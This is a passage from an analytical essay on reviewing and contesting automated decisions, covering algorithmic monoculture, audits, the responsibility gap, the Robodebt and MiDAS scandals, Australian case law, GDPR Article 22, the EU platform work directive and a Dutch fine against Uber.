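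A person who has lost a livelihood may care much more about the result than about who decided. Mok and colleagues cite research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, even if it was obviously biased against other groups. If the same is true of drivers, those who keep their accounts may find the software fair, and those who lose them may be furious whether software or a person made the decision. The small difference researchers measure in a questionnaire could disappear among people this angry. It could also grow, because a driver who has spent a week writing to a support desk may come to hate the software in a way no study participant would.

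Reasons may also be less useful in practice than they seem in theory. *Contestability on the Margins* describes research on how people in the United States and India apply for public services and appeal refusals. They needed an explanation to challenge a refusal, but an explanation was not enough, because some were afraid to complain and others lacked legal knowledge. Participants in Germany rated letters with specific reasons much higher, but they never had to act on those reasons. An asylum seeker who is afraid of the authorities might see little benefit in a clearer letter.

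Almost all the data in a 2022 review of whether people find algorithms fair came from Western democracies, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. People in countries where officials expect bribes might be happier to deal with software.

The evidence is also getting old. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. They thought the gap might shrink or even reverse if algorithms proved more accurate than people. Familiarity with AI could have the same effect, but it could also widen the gap among people who have caught a chatbot inventing facts. Until researchers repeat these experiments with people who use AI every day, the size of the gaps is weak evidence of current opinion.

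### Where an objection comes from and whether it is true

Even if better experiments showed that people object to automated decisions entirely because of bias, that wouldn't show that they are wrong. A driver might distrust all software because a film about robots frightened him as a child, and so believe that the platform has misread his GPS data. The film is a bad reason for believing this, but the platform may still have misread the data, and the only way to find out is to check. Rejecting a claim merely because of where the belief in it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

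The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give it. If people would feel that even a perfectly fair automated system was unfair, then the fact that most people feel automated decisions are unfair is very weak evidence that they are. That would undermine an argument that relies on public opinion, but not Hill's argument about unfamiliar mistakes or Vredenburgh's argument about self-advocacy, because neither depends on how many people agree.

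The same reasoning applies to people's trust in human decision-makers. If people accept final decisions from judges partly because they overestimate how well they understand judges, their acceptance is weaker evidence that those decisions are justified. The decisions might still be justified for other reasons, such as the need to protect jurors from pressure.

A favourable reaction can also be misleading. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, letters that referred to the applicable regulations scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than letters with no reasons, although the reference explained nothing about the refusal. Chen and colleagues share MacCoun's worry about manipulation, and imagine an AI court with long hearings that never change the result or soothing explanations that are untrue. The platform could similarly tell the driver that it had closed his account "in line with our community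 guidelines". He might feel slightly better treated, but he would know no more than before and still have nobody to appeal to.

Public reactions can matter even when they are mistaken. People are more likely to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair, so fewer people might comply with a court's rulings if it replaced its judges with accurate but unpopular software. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fairness gap could itself be a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to keep human judges.

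A government should not defer to every public preference. If people rated identical rulings as fairer when they came from a man, courts should still appoint women. A preference for human judges may deserve more respect, but only if there is a better reason for it, and a survey showing that many people share the preference does not provide one.

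## How errors spread and whether anyone can find them

People would have a better reason to prefer human deciders if the lack of review did more damage when software decided. In the controlled comparison, the manager and the software each wrongly close 30 accounts in 1,000, so any extra damage must come from how the mistakes are distributed and how hard they are to find. Zerilli and colleagues answered the worry about scale by pointing out that a supreme court's ruling also affects everyone. But two deciders can affect the same number of people and still distribute their mistakes very differently.

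### Judges who disagree

In San Francisco, one immigration judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%, although both applied the same law. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. These figures come from *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), a report on six years of decisions by TRAC, a nonprofit data project.

Some of the gap between judges comes from differences in their cases, because one judge may hear more people who are in detention or have no lawyer. The US Government Accountability Office used statistical controls to remove some of these differences. It estimated that an average applicant's chance of getting asylum between 2007 and 2014 still varied between courts, by 29 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative and by 38 for people who had applied to avoid removal. Differences between judges also remained.

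This inconsistency is unfair to people with good claims who get a strict judge, but it also makes a refusal less conclusive, because the next person to review the claim may judge it differently. An applicant who fails at the asylum office can go on to immigration court if she appears to have no valid immigration status (GAO 2017). At an earlier stage, when officers screen people for a credible fear of persecution, TRAC found that judges overturned about 25% of the refusals they reviewed.

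The asylum system provides that second look, which makes it a form of review. Job applicants and borrowers can get a second look without any review. If a recruiter turns a man down because she dislikes his handshake, her decision may be final, but he can apply to another firm whose recruiter doesn't care about handshakes. Disagreement between decision-makers therefore makes up for some of the harm of unreviewed decisions.

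Human deciders can lose this advantage. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, after the Trump administration had replaced much of the bench. Of the 130 judges who had served since 2021, three-quarters were denying a larger share of cases than they had in 2021. The figures don't show how many of these denials were wrong, but an applicant has less chance of a different result from a second judge when judges deny nearly every case.

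### Five lenders and one model

Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a qualified person who applies to all five is refused by all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the lenders all use the same model and so give each applicant the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10.

| Lenders that wrongly refuse the applicant | People affected if mistakes are independent | People affected if all five use one model |
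|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 10,000 |

Both columns contain 50,000 wrongful refusals, so an auditor who checked the lenders one at a time would find a 10% error rate either way. But if nobody will reconsider a refusal, one person ends up without a loan in the first case, and 10,000 do in the second, where the lenders share a model.

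Real lenders probably fall in between. If each lender after the first wrongly refuses half of the qualified people whom all the earlier ones refused, then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 625 in 100,000 qualified people, get no loan. That is a small fraction of 10,000, but 625 times as many as if the lenders' errors were independent.

The same could happen to the driver. If every ride-hailing platform in his city bought the same fraud software and gave it the same GPS data, he could lose all his accounts over one faulty reading.

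### When an arbitrary refusal becomes a wrong

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this repetition is what makes such refusals wrong, and that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender that wants profit but turns away good borrowers because of their shoelaces acts arbitrarily. But a borrower who complained would be claiming that the lender owes him the efficient pursuit of its own profits, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it has that duty.

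They allow for exceptions. A refusal based on race wrongs the applicant because it is discriminatory, not because it is arbitrary. An employer may also wrong someone who relied on its announced criteria, and criminal courts have special duties of accuracy.

The case is different when a whole sector refuses the same person, because being shut out of work or credit altogether does serious harm, and anyone who causes such harm needs to justify it. Exclusion by an arbitrary method has no justification, and even a method that makes money for lenders may not be justified if the exclusion is severe enough.

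Creel and Hellman also explain why software is prone to this. A model can pick up accidents in its training data. One system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE" on lung scans, because ambulance crews used portable scanners and people who came by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia. A tired doctor might make an equally silly mistake, but other doctors probably wouldn't make the same one on the same patients. Buying from different companies may not help if the companies trained their models on the same data.

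They recommend randomness as a remedy. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose there are ten such models, and each wrongly refuses a different tenth of the qualified applicants. If each of the five lenders picks one of the ten at random for every applicant, the error rate stays at 10%, but the chance that all five refuse a qualified applicant falls back to 1 in 100,000.

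This would protect a borrower better than it would protect the driver. Because he depended on one platform for his whole income, its decision alone caused most of the harm that Creel and Hellman fear from a whole sector. Their argument is a good reason to worry about shared software, but it understates the harm a single unreviewable decision can do.

### Better separately, worse together

A shared algorithm can also make decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that both can buy. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

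If two firms choosing from the same applicants both use the same algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list. If they use separate recruiters, the second firm gets a fresh judgement, which may identify a good candidate whom the first recruiter underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under certain conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that would leave the two firms with worse hires overall than if both kept their recruiters. Each firm would still do better to use that algorithm, whatever the other did. This does not hold for every algorithm, because one that is accurate enough makes up for the lost second opinion.

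Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger is smaller than it looks. (Raghavan worked on both papers.) They point out that recruiters are not independent either, since many overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. In their simulations, firms hired better people when they shared one algorithm that averaged the scores of many others than when each firm used its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* similarly finds, in its own hiring model, that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

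Hedden and Raghavan's objection to the argument about exclusion is more important here. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes only which ten. The five-lender calculation works only because each lender lends to everyone who meets a fixed threshold.

That reply is strong for hiring but doesn't apply to the driver. A platform has no fixed number of accounts, so it can let him back in without removing someone else. It closes an account when the estimated probability of fraud passes a threshold, which makes his case much more like the lenders' than the employers'.

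### Shared rejections in practice

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that all used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model then recommended some of them for the position, and employers were likely to reject the rest.

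The software rejected 10% of the people who applied for four positions from all four. It turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so four independent decisions at that rate would have rejected only about 3% of people every time. Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with roughly 1 in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates varied between positions, and the 4% figure is also based on a small group.

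Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Some may have been poor candidates whom good recruiters would also have rejected repeatedly. For a comparison without a shared vendor, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The rejections in that experiment fitted the pattern expected if the firms had decided independently. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons several employers would reject the same person. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the repeated rejection came from the software.

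Language models from different companies share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem. The models tested are now old, and the figure may differ for current ones.

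Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When every firm used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, about 0.3% would have got none. Here too, some of those left out may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, each firm had one job to fill. The people hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the few applicants it rated highest had several offers to choose from.

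### Finding mistakes in bulk

The uniformity that makes automated systems repeat a mistake can also make the mistake easier to find. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 people against 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. At least 52 models would have recommended each person. Several hundred recruiters could not reconsider the same 939 people without being influenced by their first judgments.

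Bommasani and colleagues also found a disparity that an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had missed. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% from black people. The second rate is 90% of the first, and American guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. But more than a tenth of individual positions fell below 80% for black applicants by a statistically significant margin. The overall ratio did not show this because positions with more favourable ratios offset them.

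Once someone finds a fault in software, an engineer can correct it for everyone. A biased official is harder to correct, because her supervisor has to notice a pattern in her decisions, rule out innocent explanations and persuade her to change, and none of this improves her colleagues' decisions. Until an engineer corrects the software, however, its fault also affects everyone, as happened with Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt software.

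But even when an audit is possible, it may not happen. Bommasani and colleagues could do theirs because pymetrics agreed to share its records, and they expect few other companies to do so. Audits also tend to look for mistakes about large, recognisable groups. Creel and Hellman note that a common method ignores groups below a certain size, and they are concerned about software that persistently misjudges even one person.

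### What disagreement between bail judges revealed

An auditor of refusals also has to find out what would have happened if the answer had been yes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a well-known 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, faced this problem. Judges in New York City decided whether defendants could go home before trial, based mainly on whether they thought the defendants would return to court. If a judge jailed a defendant, nobody could observe whether that defendant would have returned.

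The researchers got around this by comparing judges who saw similar defendants but differed greatly in leniency. The lenient judges released many people whom stricter ones would have jailed, and court records showed how those people behaved. The researchers could then ask whether an algorithm would have done better than the strict judges at choosing which of them to jail.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm to decide which defendants to jail before trial could have cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These estimates came from simulations on old records, which assumed that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations.

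Later research examined what happens when judges can ignore the advice. Creel and Hellman cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky as evidence that advisory software can produce more unequal results than people or software deciding alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Both findings concern judges who had the advice when they first decided, so neither shows how well a reviewer would do with new evidence from the person affected.

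The New York study supports the use of algorithms, but its method depended on inconsistency among human judges. If one program had decided every case with the same threshold, there would have been no releases by lenient judges to show what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related problem, which they consider perhaps the best objection to a shared algorithm. If a hiring platform initially underrates someone, recruiters stop seeing her profile, and the platform never gets the information that would correct its estimate. A platform can avoid this by randomly accepting some people it would otherwise refuse, but it has to be willing to take the risk.

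### When an audit can replace individual review

Suppose that 20 of the 30 innocent drivers lost their accounts because of the same GPS fault, and the other ten for unrelated reasons, such as a closed road. An auditor picks 100 of the 1,000 closures at random and investigates them properly, including asking the drivers for their evidence. She has about an 88% chance of picking at least one driver affected by the GPS fault. If she does, the platform can repair the fault and look for the other drivers it affected.

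An appeal could have revealed the same fault. If one driver had shown a reviewer that his GPS data was wrong, she could have found the other 19. A successful appeal against a manager who was in a bad mood might reveal only one mistake. Refusing to hear appeals can therefore do more damage when software decides, because each complaint may contain information about many other cases. A platform that audits its software well can get much of that information without appeals.

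An audit can reasonably replace individual review when each decision matters little and the same people face many of them. If a fault gives some drivers slightly worse fares, a monthly audit can find it, and the platform can pay those drivers what they lost without hearing from any of them. This works only if the auditor can establish the right answer independently, the mistakes are common enough to turn up in a sample, and the platform has to act on the auditor's findings.

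Closing an account is different, because a driver can lose his livelihood through one mistake. The audit gives each driver only a 10% chance that someone will check his case. Repairing the GPS fault might reduce the number of innocent drivers who lose their accounts in future from 30 in 1,000 to ten, but it does nothing for a driver who has already lost his because of a closed road. He gets an individual review only if the auditor happens to pick his case and has the power to reopen his account.

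## Who answers for a decision that cannot be appealed

A driver whose case the auditor never picks will not get his account back, but he might still want somebody to answer for closing it. Holding someone to account is different from granting an appeal, and either can happen without the other. In 2018 voters in Santa Clara County, California, recalled Judge Aaron Persky, largely because he had sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault, but the recall did not change the sentence. Conversely, a platform could reopen the driver's account after an appeal without asking who had closed it or why, and another honest driver could lose his account in the same way the next day.

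If nobody will change a decision, the only recourse left may be to hold someone to account for it. Automation would then do extra harm if it removed that recourse too.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. People normally blame the operator, or the manufacturer if the machine was faulty, because they control the machine and know how it behaves. Matthias thought they can lack this control and knowledge when a machine learns, because its behaviour depends on what it encounters in use and it may follow rules that no programmer wrote. If nobody could have predicted or prevented what the machine did, it seems unfair to blame anyone. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

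The usual reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing each result. Someone who chooses to keep a tiger is responsible if it bites, even without knowing whom it would bite. In the driver's case, engineers chose the training data, a buyer chose the product, and an executive let the software close accounts without a check, knowing that about 30 closures in 1,000 would be wrong. The law often makes employers pay for wrongs by their staff that the employers did not foresee, and it could do the same for software.

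Matthias could answer that paying for harm is different from being to blame for it. That is true, but it also applies to the manager. If she closed an innocent driver's account after carefully reviewing misleading records, the platform might owe him money even though nobody had behaved badly.

Even if there is a gap in responsibility for the closure, someone is responsible for the refusal to reconsider it. A person, not a learning algorithm, decided that drivers could not appeal, and that person could easily have foreseen what this would mean for the innocent ones. Zerilli and colleagues argued that software needs no threat of penalties because it has no bad motives, but that does not excuse the person who ruled out appeals.

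Two scandals over automated government systems show how hard it can be to make such people answer. Neither system worked by learning, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to them. People wrote the rules and could have read them at any time.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged people's yearly income to identify supposed welfare debts, ran from 2015 to 2019. The income figures came from tax records, but the amount a person could receive depended on what they earned each fortnight.

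Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. Nobody earning $1,000 a fortnight may receive this benefit. Her $26,000 of income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have earned too much to qualify during the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and to owe the $6,500 she received.

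The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how this had happened. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains that staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year by contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance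 team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials, only about 40% of people had made contact at all.

Officials had reason to know before the scheme began that the method was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

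People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but their appeals changed decisions without making anyone answer for them. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The commission found that the department then corrected the debt of the person who had appealed and kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal against them. The Canberra Times quotes the commission's finding that this "shielded" the government from bad publicity.

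The government gave up the scheme in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It later refunded the money, and in 2021 a court approved a settlement of about $112 million. The commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, which allowed claimants to return to court with a new allegation of misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further $475 million in compensation. Many claimants can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring them more. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion, but the scheme has cost the government more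 than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

The judge thought it might have been hard to prove at trial what individual officials had known. But making the government liable for their conduct would have been "smooth sailing", despite the use of software, because the officials were its employees doing its work.

Holding individuals to account was harder. The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, NACC (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was helping to prepare the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC referred neither for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences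 beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four. One was the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister. The Royal Commission had found that, by failing to ask why the legal warning had disappeared, he allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison replied that the new findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet (*Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, 2026).

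The software did what officials had designed it to do. An early version in 2015, which relied on staff instead of automation, also treated the tax figures as proof of a debt if the recipient did not reply. The main fault was therefore in the rule, and in the people who kept it after lawyers and tribunals had told them it was wrong. But automation made the fault far more damaging, because the department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, which it could not have done if staff had needed to telephone each person and check with their employer first.

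### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state had been short of money since the 2008 financial crisis, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

MiDAS had a flaw very similar to Robodebt's. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in 2018 how the system spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks, even if they had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. If the result didn't match their claim, the system sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. Some answers automatically led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to return the form. The agency could therefore record someone as having committed fraud because they had moved house and never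 saw the questionnaire.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling from the Sixth Circuit, reports that the state reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. If the driver's platform had the same error rate, 930 of its 1,000 closures would be wrong instead of 30. The state could discover this without a sophisticated audit once it decided to check.

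By law, a claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and a state court. But the 2019 ruling describes claimants who mostly learned of the finding after the 30-day appeal period had ended, and an agency that did not answer their calls. For them, the decision was unreviewable in practice, and the agency took money from their wages and tax refunds.

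The same district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) describes in unusual detail how responsibility was divided. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", though it is unclear which director received it. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from 2014, said she had not known of any problems apart from an occasional "hiccup". The head of the unit that collected the money said she had never heard of the 93% error rate and had no power to stop collection. When people rang her unit about an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call another number.

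Each of these people could point to someone else who had made the decision or could have changed it. That can happen in any large organisation, but it is easier when no employee has to sign the finding of fraud. Still, staff eventually noticed that the system was finding fraud too often, and Moffett-Massey had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015. When a federal official told her the next month that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone has committed fraud, she disputed it.

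The lawsuits did little to hold individuals accountable. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit granted Geskey and Moffett-Massey qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. Claims against two of the contractors that had helped build the system were still pending at the time.

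In a separate case, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that wrongly accused claimants could recover money from the state (Michigan Public, 2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General announced final approval in January 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused, of whom about 8,100 were eligible for payment. The settlement averages roughly $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees. People whose money the state had first seized before 9 March 2015 got nothing from it.

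As in Australia, people wrote the bad rule. The state later admitted that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. A check would have helped only if the checker had known that an average proves nothing and had been free to reject the finding. The staff who prepared files on bankrupt claimants, for example, passed the accusations on without examining them.

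### A letter without a decision

Officials can also avoid answering for what their computers produce by arguing that no one made a decision. The Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia accepted such an argument in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Mr Pintarich owed a large tax debt, including interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to him, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which it described as including the interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest. An officer had generated the letter by entering some details into a computer template, and had not read it before it went out.

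Two of the three judges ruled against Mr Pintarich. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter appeared to express a decision to cancel the rest of the interest, but nobody at the tax office had reached that conclusion, so there was no decision to bind the office.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since computers now carry out some or all of a process that once took place in an official's head. He was also concerned that an agency could send someone a clear official letter, let them rely on it, and then disown it by giving evidence about what its staff had or had not been thinking.

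The dissent seems more convincing as a general rule. A taxpayer who receives a letter has no way to know whether a mental process preceded it. Under the majority's test, people might also be unable to challenge an automated refusal, because much of Australian law on judicial review applies only to "decisions". But the ruling may be narrower than this suggests, because the tax office had not set up the template to decide whether to cancel interest. The letter was therefore more like a clerk's typing error than the output of a system that an agency had chosen to rely on.

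Parliament can solve the problem by saying whose decision it is. Australian social security law already treats a decision made by an approved computer program as a decision of the head of the department. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, and a body to audit those decisions. The government said it would consider both, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In November 2024, it began a public consultation on the framework.

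### Jurors and judges

The objection that nobody answers for software's decisions also applies to jurors, who are among the most respected human decision-makers. Since *Bushell's Case*, English judges have been unable to punish jurors for a verdict. They can punish jurors only for their conduct, and a juror who researches the case online can go to prison. In *Clark v. United States* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a juror's punishment for hiding her connection to the defendant. She had also held out for an acquittal, but she was not punished for her vote.

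Judges usually cannot be sued either, even for terrible decisions. In 1971 an Indiana mother asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda. He signed the petition the same day, without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to speak for the girl. Linda went into hospital believing she was having her appendix out, and learned the truth only after she had married and could not conceive. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Linda could not sue Stump, because he had been acting as a judge and had not clearly lacked the power to hear such a request.

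The usual justification for this immunity is that judges must be able to rule against powerful or vindictive people without fear of a lawsuit. Someone who loses can appeal instead of suing. Justice Powell, who had written the opinion in *Mathews*, pointed out in dissent that the way Stump handled the case had made an appeal impossible. Powell thought immunity should not apply when a judge has closed off every other remedy. His argument suggests that the less review a decision gets, the more its maker should have to answer for it in some other way.

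Juries are the hardest case for that principle, since an acquittal is final and the jurors answer to nobody. But a juror's power is limited in other ways that the manager's is not, and the public benefits from protecting jurors from the government but not from protecting the manager from her own employer.

### What the manager's accountability is worth

The manager can at least be questioned and dismissed, but only if her director learns that something is wrong. Without appeals, he may never hear from the drivers who could have told him. A manager who wrongly closes 30 accounts in 1,000 looks as competent as one who closes none wrongly. If the director judges her work by the number of accounts she closes, the wrongful closures might even help her get a bonus.

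Her presence is probably more useful before the decision than after it. She could refuse to close accounts on evidence she thought was bad, or warn the director that the GPS data looked strange. Software that closes accounts automatically removes that opportunity. The warnings in Australia and Michigan show that objections may achieve little if senior people don't want to listen, though staff complaints did eventually help stop MiDAS.

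The platform could also make a named executive answer for its software, require her to have a sample of closures investigated every month, and give her the power to switch the software off. If she ignored a high error rate, the board could dismiss her. She would be easier to hold to account than a manager whose decisions nobody checked, because the investigations would provide evidence of how often the software was wrong.

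If a platform makes nobody answerable for its software's decisions, drivers are worse off than they would be under even a poorly supervised manager, because there is no one whose work the board would think to question. Many actual automated decisions differ from human ones in this way, but the platform creates the difference by how it assigns responsibility.

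## Rights to contest automated decisions and what they deliver

European lawmakers have limited platforms' freedom to make that choice by giving people rights against automated decisions that nobody has against the same decisions made by a person. These rights could let the driver have the software's decision reviewed, while the manager's would remain final. Their value to him depends on what he can prove and on whether the person who reviews his case is able and willing to change the result.

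### Laws that treat software differently

France's data protection law of January 1978 prohibited courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Officials and companies could use a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. People could also learn and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing when someone used its results against them.

The EU adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive, which covered decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like a person's work, creditworthiness or reliability. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in 2018. Under Article 22, a company may not use automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with them, a law authorises it, or they have explicitly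 consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

If the manager closes the driver's account, Article 22 doesn't apply. The GDPR entitles him to see the data the platform holds about him, but not to have a second person reconsider her decision. This looks like the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticize, though Vredenburgh would remove it by giving him the same protection against human and automated decisions.

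Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company has an incentive to claim that a person was involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made one version of this claim harder to defend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

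The same court ruled on explanations in February 2025, after a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had used the data to reach its result. The agency could not meet this requirement by supplying a complicated formula, but it might do so by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

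A newer EU law, the 2024 directive on platform work, fits the driver's case more closely. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. If software made or supported the decision, the worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. A manager who decided without software would therefore owe the driver less than one who followed a software recommendation.

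### Uber's drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far for breaking Article 22, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case concerned automated decisions about drivers suspected of fraud. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, it began with complaints from 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

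Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the suspected fraud consisted of taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch authority found that the software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were closed. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told them enough about the automation.

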